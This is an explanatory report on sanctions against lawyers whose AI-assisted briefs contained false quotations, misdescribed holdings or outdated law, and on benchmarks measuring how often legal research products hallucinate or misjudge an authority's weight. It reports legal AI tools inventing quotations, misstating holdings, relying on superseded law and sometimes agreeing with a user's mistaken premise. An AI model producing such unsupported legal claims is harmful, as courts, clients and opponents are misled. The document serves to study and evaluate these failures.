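In *Gonzalez-Servin v. Ford Motor* (2011), two sets of plaintiffs appealed the transfer of their lawsuits to foreign courts, and their lawyers ignored or barely discussed recent Seventh Circuit decisions that went against them. Judge Richard Posner wrote that an appellant may ask the court to overrule or distinguish such a precedent, but may not pretend that it doesn't exist. His opinion included photographs of an ostrich with its head in the sand and a man in a suit doing the same. He imposed no fine, but the lawyers lost their appeals and were publicly rebuked.

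Under these decisions, lawyers can overstate what a precedent supports as long as the judge can see that they are doing so. They are more likely to be sanctioned when a brief conceals authority the judge would need to test the claim.

### Real cases with invented contents

The AI cases have mostly raised the easier question of whether the cited opinion contains what the lawyer attributed to it. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), for example, the three citations the judges singled out all referred to real authorities. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was challenging a sentence that the trial judge had increased because of his client's leadership role in drug trafficking. Howe's staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters AI product, and he spent six hours reworking the draft it produced. The judges first became suspicious when they saw that his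 brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Three quotations in the brief appear in none of the cited sources. Howe also misdescribed two earlier decisions. He wrote that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a similar sentence increase, but it had upheld one. He also wrote that the court in *United States v. Anthony* had vacated an increase because nothing showed that the defendant supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded the point. The court had instead ruled on how to count for purposes of the increase, which was irrelevant to Farris.

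The panel denied Howe payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, all for misusing real sources. It gave him credit for his candor, but held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". Citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, the panel also warned that lawyers must check the output of tools from trusted legal publishers. The problem recurred in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, according to *Commit or Abstain* (Demir, 2026). A federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

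The cases cited in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, 2026) were also all real. In opposing an attempt to add documents to the record in a dispute over medication coverage, government lawyer Rudy Renfer attributed invented quotations and rulings to three Fourth Circuit opinions, and cited page 296 of one that ends on page 295. He first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him under oath.

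Renfer said he had meant to check the text. The judge still found that he had acted knowingly, because he chose to use an AI tool, told his assistant to file the result, and could have foreseen that such tools invent authority. The same reasoning could apply to an unchecked AI statement about whether a case is still good law. The judge would normally have imposed a serious sanction, but issued only a public reprimand because Renfer had already lost his job.

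The judge relied on the court's inherent authority instead of Rule 11, explaining that the legal contentions in Renfer's filings "were valid" even though the quotations and holdings were not. Under this reading, an error of weight such as accurately quoting a repealed statute can violate Rule 11 if it leaves the lawyer's contention without support in current law, even though inventing a quotation for a correct rule does not.

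One of Renfer's citations arguably contained a weighting error too. He wrote that the Fourth Circuit had held, in *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal*, that courts review an agency's decision only on the record the agency had before it. The opinion contains similar words, but with the qualifier "typically" and at the start of a sentence explaining why environmental cases are different. Renfer turned a passing statement of the general rule into a holding. The judge wrote that Renfer had "at best" misquoted the case, and did not discuss whether the remark was a holding or dictum.

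### The correction that removed only quotation marks

In January 2026, opposing counsel in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, pointed out false quotations and legal propositions in a brief signed by Richard Rollo of the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day. According to Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the correction removed quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the law. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for example, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have financial interests aligned with it. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

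Rollo then wrote to the court that his authorities "are real" and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side should have talked to him first. Will replied that lawyers have nothing to negotiate when one of them has given a court false citations. She ordered Rollo to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and to say whether he had read the opinions before correcting the brief. The firm and Rollo apologized and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

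Will, of the Delaware Chancery Court, fined Rollo, a Richards Layton & Finger attorney, $2,500 on November 13, 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was testing an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Will did not fine the firm because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* attributes the fine to Rollo's careless failure to verify the brief.

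It is hard to tell how much of this fine was for fabrication and how much was for misuse. Will's July order refers to "non-existent citations" as well as misrepresentations, while Rollo and Brinsa both describe the cases as real. Rollo's clients had already won the underlying dispute, but Will applied Delaware's version of Rule 11 anyway. She and the judge in *Fivehouse* therefore responded differently to false support for a position that may be legally sound.

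A California lawyer had tried a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. According to *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties*, he deleted some invented quotations without changing the surrounding text, and elsewhere removed quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. In December 2025 the court fined him $15,500 for 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that the judge used a formula from a recent Oregon appeals court decision, which sets $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The formula sets no amount for misdescribing a holding or citing an overruled case.

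### How much of each sanction was for misuse

Most judges don't set a separate penalty for each kind of citation error. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against the businessman Mike Lindell, a Colorado judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each in July 2025. Charlotin counts four fabricated cases, two false quotations and five misrepresented cases in their filing. The judge's earlier order to show cause had mentioned nearly thirty defective citations. The judge listed invented cases, misdescribed cases, and misstatements about whether a decision came from a binding court such as the Tenth Circuit. Those misstatements are errors of weight, because labeling a trial judge's decision as a Tenth Circuit one makes it look binding. But the judge called the invented cases the most egregious defect and fined the lawyers for the filing as a whole.

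*Lewis v. Eagle County*, the Colorado case with one citation to a repealed law, ended in a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. Charlotin records no separate amount for that citation. A Quebec tribunal decision from the same week also has the "repealed law" label, along with other faults, and Charlotin records no sanction for it.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit imposed more than $100,000 in sanctions on two lawyers, according to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. Their briefs contained more than 24 fake citations, which the panel treated as "misconduct in arguing the appeal", according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The lawyers also misused real cases. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026)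 gives the example of *United States v. Alvarez*, which they cited for the claim that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements. The plurality opinion in *Alvarez* rejects a general exception for false speech. Because the brief claimed the opposite of what the opinion says, the panel did not need to consider how much weight a plurality carries.

| Case | Invented authorities | Misuse of real authorities | Sanction | Part owed to misuse |
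|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | None identified | Three false quotations, two misdescribed decisions | No pay, removal, referral for discipline | All |
| *Fivehouse* | None | False quotations and holdings from three opinions | Public reprimand | All |
| *Matter of Matos* (New York, 2025) | None in Charlotin's count | Three misrepresented cases | Public censure | All, on that count |
| *Couvrette* | 15 cases | Eight false quotations, uncorrected false statements of law | $15,500 fine, opponents' legal fees, dismissal of the claims | $8,000 of the fine, all for quotations |
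| *Coomer* | Four cases | False quotations, misrepresented cases, wrong courts | $3,000 for each lawyer | No breakdown |
| *Lewis* | Four cases | Four misrepresented cases, one repealed law | $3,000 fine, $25,000 costs | No breakdown |
| *Whiting* | Included in more than 24 fake citations | False quotations, unsupported propositions | Over $100,000 | No breakdown |
| *Leiske* | Accounts differ | False quotations and propositions | $2,500 fine | No breakdown |

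No judge in these cases imposed sanctions for a weighting error alone. Judges who mentioned a wrong court or a repealed law had also found fabricated cases. Other reported sanctions also group these errors together. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a $2,900 fine for filings with dozens of "misrepresented or fake cases". Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case over "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings.

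The size of a sanction is also a poor guide to how seriously judges take each kind of error, because it depends heavily on how the lawyer behaves afterward. The judge in *Fivehouse* listed Renfer's lack of candor among the reasons that would ordinarily justify a serious sanction. *5th Circ. Sanctions Atty Over AI-Generated Errors In Brief* (Berg, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit rebuked a lawyer for not being more forthcoming about her use of AI. The court also wrote that ignorance of the risks is no longer an excuse, if it ever was (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Kegler Brown, a law firm that compared *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week, concluded that courts agree on the duty to verify but disagree on how harshly to enforce it.

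### New filing rules in Florida and Texas

Under a Florida rule that took effect on June 15, 2026, everyone who signs a court filing, including people without lawyers, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced local courts' differing AI disclosure requirements with this statewide rule. An older clause requires good grounds for the filing, but only to the best of the signer's knowledge. The new clause has no such qualifier, so an honest mistake can violate it. Judges may respond to a violation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

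The rule clearly requires cited authorities to exist, but the justices did not define "accurately cited". On a narrow reading, the name, number, page and quotation must be right, and perhaps the case must support the claim. The *Bluebook*, the standard American citation manual, offers an argument for a broader reading. It tells lawyers to add a note when a later court has overruled the case, and to mark a dictum or dissent as such, so an unmarked citation to an overruled case is arguably incomplete and therefore inaccurate. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, because the justices' stated concern was AI content that looks plausible but is inaccurate, including fabricated authorities, and they gave no sign of wanting to regulate arguments about precedent.

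Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would represent that they have verified the filing's accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". An official comment addresses weight directly by stating that the rule is not meant to govern disputes about the "interpretation, application, or persuasive force of existing authorities". The court published the draft in June and expected it to take effect on October 1, after a comment period, but Demir still called it a proposal in October.

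The Texas comment seems to exclude most errors of weight, but it excludes only "disputes", so it probably doesn't cover citing a repealed statute, since the repeal isn't in dispute. Another change in the draft may matter more, because it would let judges punish a filing just for being groundless. The current Texas rule also requires that the signer acted in bad faith or to harass someone. "Groundless" means having no basis in law and no good-faith argument for changing the law, which could describe a motion that rests entirely on an overruled case. A judge would still have to presume good faith, keep the penalty proportionate, and try or rule out milder sanctions before striking the filing or dismissing the case.

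Other rules focus on checking AI output. Connecticut's judges now require filers to independently verify all AI-generated citations and authorities, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the Tenth Circuit now requires human review of filings that use AI. Demir notes that California's state bar has proposed amending its candor rule to include a duty to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. How far any of these measures covers real authorities given the wrong weight depends on what judges count as verification or accuracy.

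### Should sanctions extend to weight?

English barristers have a broader duty than American lawyers. The Bar Standards Board's handbook requires them to take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions and statutes before the court, including those that hurt their client, and forbids them to mislead the court knowingly or recklessly. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister cited five invented cases and also treated a council's power to house a homeless man during a review as a legal duty. The judge ordered the barrister and the solicitors to pay £2,000 each. Even under this broader duty, the overstated statute was found in a case that also involved fabricated citations. The same is true of *Munir*, a November 2025 immigration case that ended in a referral to the bar. Charlotin counts one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones in it.

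One argument for sanctioning errors of weight is that a judge who relies on an overruled case is as likely to reach the wrong result as one who relies on an invented case. The overruled case is also harder to catch, especially for an opponent without a lawyer, who may have no access to a citator. If courts punish only inventions, lawyers and software companies have reason to check that cases exist and that quotations match, but little reason to check anything else. The corrections in *Leiske* and *Couvrette* show how easily a lawyer can fix the visible error and still rely on bad law.

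The case against sanctioning lawyers for misweighting a real case is that its weight is often what the parties are arguing about. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a statement was necessary to a decision, and a judge who finds an argument wrong may be tempted to call it dishonest. Some overstatements also turn out to be right. A lawyer who argued in 2025 that little was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent protecting the heads of independent agencies from being fired without cause, went further than the lower courts could accept, but the Supreme Court overruled the precedent the next year. The history of Rule 11 is another reason for caution. A 1983 revision made sanctions mandatory, which led to many side disputes over sanctions and strong complaints from civil rights plaintiffs that they were being targeted. In response, the rulemakers made sanctions discretionary in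 1993 and added the 21-day correction period.

Strict liability for every citation error would also cover ordinary slips. The *Fivehouse* order itself cites Rule 11(b)(3) for the certification about legal contentions, which is in Rule 11(b)(2).

The objection about honest advocacy is strong for some errors of weight and weak for others. Deciding whether a passage is dictum, or how far a holding extends, takes judgment, and courts usually respond to a bad argument by rejecting it. But a lawyer can usually look up whether a court has overruled a case on the point at issue, whether a statute is in force, which court issued a decision and whether a passage comes from a dissent. Sanctioning these errors, after giving lawyers a chance to correct the brief, would restrict little legitimate argument. Lawyers could still ask a court to revive an overruled rule, as long as they disclosed that it was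 overruled. A lawyer who presented older trial court rulings as current law in a Georgia federal court, without mentioning *Lapham*, could face a sanction. A lawyer who cited *Lapham* openly but read it too broadly would risk only losing the argument.

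## Testing legal research products

Lawyers answer to the court for what a research product tells them, so they need to know how often it errs. Few outsiders have measured this. The most detailed test dates from spring 2024, and the vendors have since updated or replaced the products it covered. Later tests cover other products or tasks, and none reports how often a product gives a real authority the wrong weight.

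### The first measurements

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho (2024) made the first large measurement of legal hallucinations by questioning general-purpose language models about real American cases, without giving them a legal database to search. The models hallucinated between 58 and 82 percent of the time on average, according to a later summary by Magesh and colleagues. Many of the questions concerned plain facts, such as which court decided a case. One task came closer to testing weight by asking whether two cases agreed, and most models did no better than guessing. A model that fails this task will have trouble recognizing that a later decision rejected an earlier one. A model that passes could still misweight cases, since two cases can disagree without either controlling the other.

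The same four researchers and two colleagues then tested products that do search a legal database. They put together 202 queries in four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course.
- 70 questions that depend on place or time, about splits between circuits, overturned cases and new developments. One asks whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
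- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels.
- 30 questions of factual recall, such as who wrote a particular opinion.

The researchers registered the queries publicly on March 22, 2024, before running them, so that they could not pick questions based on which ones caused problems. Over the next month they ran each query on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4, which had no database and was instructed to cite cases and avoid hedging. They ran the queries on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader re-graded 48 of the answers and chose the same final label 85 percent of the time.

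An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it. It counted as incomplete if the product refused to answer or cited nothing for its key claims. It counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that the sources it cited did not support it.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
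| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so searching a database helped. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. It searches only Thomson Reuters' practice guides, not cases and statutes. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 21 percent of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with 44 percent for AI-Assisted Research and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI.

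Answers from AI-Assisted Research averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers had more chances to fail, because one false statement anywhere made the whole answer count as a hallucination. They also take lawyers more time to check.

Questions about place and time, where an authority's weight matters most, produced only slightly more hallucinations than the rest. The products sometimes handled these questions well. One query wrongly assumed that a six-year time limit applied to certain retaliation claims under the False Claims Act, an issue that had reached the Supreme Court before Congress amended the statute. Lexis+ AI pointed out the error and cited the amended section. When asked about an appeals court's test for whether an invention is obvious, AI-Assisted Research correctly explained that the Supreme Court had rejected a rigid version of the test.

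### How much of this was wrong weight

The hallucination rates combine errors of weight with misrepresentations and other false statements. The study does not fully separate them, but it comes closest in a table of contributing causes, which Magesh and colleagues inferred by comparing each hallucinated answer with the documents the product had retrieved.

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
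|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Inapplicable authority, which includes overruled cases and sources from the wrong court, is the error category closest to wrong weight. Multiplying its share of hallucinations by the overall hallucination rate gives a rough rate across all queries. That rate is about 6.5 percent for Lexis+ AI (17 percent times 0.38), 7.6 percent for AI-Assisted Research (33 percent times 0.23), and 5.8 percent for Ask Practical Law AI (17 percent times 0.34).

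AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI, but the two relied on inapplicable authority about equally often. Most of the gap came from reasoning errors, such as misreading a passage that the product had correctly retrieved. On this evidence, a buyer who cared mainly about how the products weighed authority would have had little reason to prefer either.

The evidence is thin, however, because the percentages correspond to only about 13 answers from Lexis+ AI, 15 from AI-Assisted Research and 12 from Ask Practical Law AI. Finding 13 such answers among 202 is consistent with Lexis+ AI having a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 11 percent on questions like these.

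The category also matches weighting errors only loosely, since it includes some irrelevant sources and leaves out dicta. Many of the answers in it had other causes of error too. Because the grading covered whole answers, the figures can't show what share of individual citations had the wrong weight.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. More than a third concerned changes in the law or differences between courts. That may be a larger share than in a lawyer's ordinary week, but only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The researchers wanted to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as vendors claimed, and wrote that they were not estimating how often legal AI hallucinates in everyday use.

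### What "hallucination-free" covered

Vendors had made strong claims for their products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive promised answers "grounded in good law". Another executive there, Mike Dahn, said on a podcast that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext (2024) pointed out that Dahn had been talking about a different product, AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for something it was not built to do. The law firm technologist Greg Lambert asked Westlaw's research tool one of the study's trick questions, which had the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the same-sex marriage case, and the tool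 corrected the mistake.

The researchers replied that they had asked Thomson Reuters for access to AI-Assisted Research three times and the company had refused. It granted access after the criticism. The objection to the first comparison was fair because AI-Assisted Research was the better-suited product. When tested, it hallucinated about twice as often as the product already in the study, but it also gave about twice as many accurate answers.

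LexisNexis' chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken a "wider position" than the company on what counts as a hallucination, and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate. He said that "linked" means the user can open the cited source, and that the product could not validate a citation that has no link. He also said that the product checks citations against Shepard's and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. Within weeks the company was advertising the same study. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) claimed an accuracy rate more than three times that of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI.

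Narrowly read, LexisNexis promises that a linked citation leads to a real document. This is valuable because it rules out fabricated cases, but a product can still misrepresent a real case or give it the wrong weight. Magesh and colleagues observed that a product could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be hallucination-free by this definition. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real but obscure unpublished decision by someone else.

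Dahn's claim was also narrow. He added that his team rarely saw "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". The promise of answers "grounded in good law" is different, because whether a case is good law is a question of weight. By the researchers' count, inapplicable authority contributed to nearly a quarter of the hallucinated answers from AI-Assisted Research, so the product fell short of that promise in 2024.

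In 2026 Thomson Reuters began offering early access to a rebuilt CoCounsel, which it markets as "fiduciary-grade". According to the law firm Steptoe, the company defines the term to mean that every output rests on authoritative, verified content and every citation links to a source the lawyer can read. A lawyer can use the link to check how much weight an authority deserves, but the link does not show that the product gave it the right weight.

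### How far the 2024 figures have aged

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying the study today. The study did not cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or the CoCounsel product Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate than the study did, but neither company has published data that would let outsiders compare.

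Newer products do not always cite more accurately. Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which citation hallucinations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and the comparison did not measure errors of weight separately. The *Farris* brief contained false quotations and misdescribed cases, which shows that a lawyer could still get unreliable text from CoCounsel after August 2025, though one brief cannot show how often this happens.

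*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the evidence on legal AI, notes that the few existing studies of newer tools measure different tasks and that each covers particular products at one point in time.

### Lawyers as the baseline

The closest successor to the 2024 study is *VLAIR*, a report on legal research published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT with web search. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers from one American firm answered the same questions without generative AI, which gave the study a human baseline that Magesh and colleagues lacked.

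Vals AI collected the products' answers in July 2025. At least two graders, all lawyers or law librarians, scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the total score, the quality of the cited sources ("authoritativeness") for 40 percent, and presentation for 10 percent.

The four products scored between 78 and 81 percent on accuracy, while the lawyers averaged 71 percent, according to LawNext (2025). On authoritativeness, the specialist products averaged 76 percent and ChatGPT 70 percent, and the lawyers scored lower than all four. The lawyers lost some points because their short answers often missed parts of the model answer. But on one question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofits, they scored 18 percent partly because the case they cited was not authoritative. Because lawyers also misjudge authority, a perfect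 score may be the wrong standard for a firm deciding whether to use a product.

The authoritativeness score is the nearest thing to a published measure of weight. An answer earns all three points if it cites the sources in the model answer, or two if its sources are weaker. The scoring guide's examples of weaker sources include a lower court when a higher one also decided the matter, a court from a non-binding jurisdiction, and law since amended or superseded. Citing a source that does not support the answer can reduce the score to one point or zero, so misrepresenting a source can lose more points than giving it the wrong weight.

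The penalty for wrong weight is small. An answer with a correct conclusion, good presentation and a superseded source would get 50 points for accuracy, about 27 of 40 for authoritativeness and 10 for presentation, or about 87 out of 100. It would lose more if the source had led to a wrong conclusion. The guide is also inconsistent. It defines a valid citation as one that remains good law, then lists superseded law among citations that are "relevant and valid".

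Vals AI did not publish how many answers earned each score, so the average of about 76 percent can't be converted into a rate of weighting errors. The average would be about 76 percent with no weighting errors if about three quarters of the answers earned full marks and the rest earned nothing because they cited no source. It would be the same if 72 percent of answers earned two of the three points because they cited weaker sources and the rest earned all three.

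The test also made questions of jurisdiction easier than they are in practice. Each question specified which body of law to search, such as "Search federal case law". Even so, average scores were 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. On a question about hospital financial assistance, a full answer had to mention a Colorado program that was ending on July 1, 2025, just before Vals AI collected the answers. None of the specialist products found the Colorado law, so none reported that it had been repealed.

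The largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in Vals AI's legal research report, and vLex joined but withdrew before publication, according to LawNext. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before it publishes. In Vals AI's first legal AI study, LexisNexis had already withdrawn its product from every task except legal research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals AI then moved research into a separate report. Vendors that expect poor scores have a reason to stay out, so the published scores may be higher than those the market as a whole would get. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

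### Fifty states and recent rules

Stanford researchers tested Westlaw and Lexis again, on a narrower task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that survey the law of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. The answer key came from a compilation that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months preparing.

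Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the laws in the answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong, so a lawyer using it would have had to weed out many irrelevant statutes. For instance, it reported that Alaska allows the food stamp deduction and cited unrelated sections of the state's code. Lexis+ AI was right in 69 percent of its yes answers but found only 29 percent of the laws.

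The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the commercial products. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they supplied with each question. The government's compilation also had gaps. When Afane and colleagues checked the apparent mistakes of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, they found that many were laws the government attorneys had overlooked. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. The researchers lacked the resources to make the same correction for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, so some of those products' apparent errors may also have been correct answers.

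The recurring problems included misread statutory exceptions, which are errors of scope. The accuracy figures combine these errors with failures to find the statute.

Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (October 2026) shows the problem of outdated law more clearly. It tested 25 general-purpose models on 262 questions written by experts, who also listed the points a good answer to each should contain. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, included 75.4 percent of the listed points on average, but it included every point on only 26.3 percent of the questions. On rules from 2025 and 2026, the models included 7.3 percent of the points, compared with 64 percent for established law. With web search, the best model included 43.1 percent of the points on the recent rules.

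The scores don't distinguish answers that apply a replaced rule, which is a weighting error, from answers that only omit the new rule, which are incomplete. They do show that outdated knowledge of the law is a serious weakness even in the strongest current models when they answer from memory. A research product connected to an up-to-date database might do better.

### Expert preferences and vendors' own tests

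In other evaluations, experts choose the answer they prefer. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which sixteen professors answered 40 contract law questions and then compared answers without knowing which came from AI. They preferred the AI's answer in three quarters of nearly 3,000 comparisons. *From Process to Evidence* notes that the professors judged which answer would be better for students, not whether it was correct by a fixed standard. A clear and thorough answer could therefore win even if it overstated the weight of a case.

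In a smaller comparison reported in February 2025, three law librarians tried Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI on three research scenarios each. According to LawNext (2025), the librarians found all three products competent on basic questions but sometimes inconsistent, and recommended them only as a starting point. Three scenarios can illustrate how the products differ but are too few to estimate an error rate.

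Thomson Reuters has built a test, CoCoBench, with hundreds of tasks written by attorneys. More than 100 legal experts contributed, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a trial of CoCounsel Legal on 50 of the tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours. Attorneys judged CoCounsel's work better than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40 percent of them. Alexander, a Thomson Reuters vice president, does not report how many of the remaining answers were as good as the expert's and how many were worse.

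CoCoBench's error categories are more useful than its headline result. They separate misattribution, where a real case does not support the claim attached to it, from fabricated authorities, faulty reasoning and missing citations. The test also grades misattribution by severity. But Alexander gives no rate for any of these errors and does not mention a category for overruled or non-binding authority.

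The tests differ in how they would treat an answer that relies on outdated law:

| Test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products and GPT-4 (2024) | The whole answer counts as hallucinated |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT (2025) | Loses one of three points for authoritativeness, and accuracy points if the conclusion is wrong |
| Fifty-state survey tools (2026) | Loses the question only if the yes or no is wrong |
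| AI and contract law professors (2026) | May lose the comparison, if the professor notices |
| CoCounsel Legal (2026) | Attorneys may mark it down, but no count is public |
| General models on immigration law (2026) | Misses any listed point that requires the current rule |

### What to ask about an accuracy figure

A buyer who sees a legal research product advertised as 95 percent accurate should first find out which product, version and task the figure describes. On a page about assessing the accuracy of legal AI, Thomson Reuters promotes CoCounsel's results in the first Vals AI study. That study covered tasks such as summarizing documents and building chronologies, but not legal research, so good results in it don't show that CoCounsel can recognize an overruled case.

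The buyer should then ask what the 95 percent is a percentage of. If 95 percent of individual statements are correct and errors occur independently, about 40 percent of ten-statement answers would contain at least one error. Excluding refusals can also raise the figure. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on about 20 percent of all queries in 2024, but on more than half of those where its answer was either accurate or hallucinated. Partial credit can have a similar effect. The best immigration model covered three quarters of the required points but gave a complete answer only about a quarter of the time.

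The vendor's definition of an error needs the same scrutiny. A buyer can ask whether the graders opened the cited cases, and whether they would have marked an answer wrong for relying on a dictum, a vacated decision or a trial court ruling that a higher court had displaced. If the vendor counted these errors, it should be able to report them separately. If it checked only that citations link to real documents, its error rate does not measure whether the product gave those authorities the right weight.

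Advertising can misstate what an independent score measures. A press release on Business Wire claimed that Alexi was "8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law", based on the Vals AI report. The claim seems to come from the report's authoritativeness scores. Those scores average points for source quality and include partial credit for superseded law, so they don't measure how likely a product is to cite valid law.

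It also matters who wrote the questions, who graded the answers and whether the vendor saw the questions beforehand. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions private so that developers could not tune products to them. A vendor confident in its figure could share its questions, answers and grades, or let customers run and publish their own tests. The researchers had to enter every query by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms of service prohibited automated access in 2024.

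A firm can run a small test using questions from its own practice to which it already knows the answers. For some of these questions, the answer should depend on how much weight an authority carries. Examples include questions involving an overruled case that many later opinions quote, a split between circuits, a recently amended statute, or a famous remark that was only dictum. It helps to run each question several times because the same product can answer differently on different days. Even if a product makes no weighting errors on thirty questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

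## Why the tools misjudge authority, and what repairs have been tried

A legal AI product can lose information about an authority's weight when it searches its database, when it cuts opinions into passages, when its language model writes, or when it attaches citations. The stage at which this happens determines whether a better search, a newer model or a check on the finished draft would prevent the weighting errors a firm finds in its own test.

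Outsiders can see only part of this process. The products that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 listed the documents they retrieved but did not show which passages went to the language model, so an error often had several possible explanations. Experiments on models that researchers can run themselves give firmer evidence, but the systems they test are simpler than the commercial ones.

### Search by similar wording

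Most retrieval systems rank documents by how closely their text resembles the question. This method can fail even to find documents on the right subject. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Magesh and colleagues suggest that similar wording is probably also why Lexis+ AI offered a real but irrelevant decision when asked about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The decision was a short order that used the word "judge" nine times, and its plaintiff was named William Luther.

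A search that used similarity alone would also ignore a court's rank and the date of its decision by design. One can only infer how much this explains errors in the commercial products, because they don't rely on similarity alone. AI-Assisted Research, for example, drew on Westlaw's editorial summaries and KeyCite's markers.

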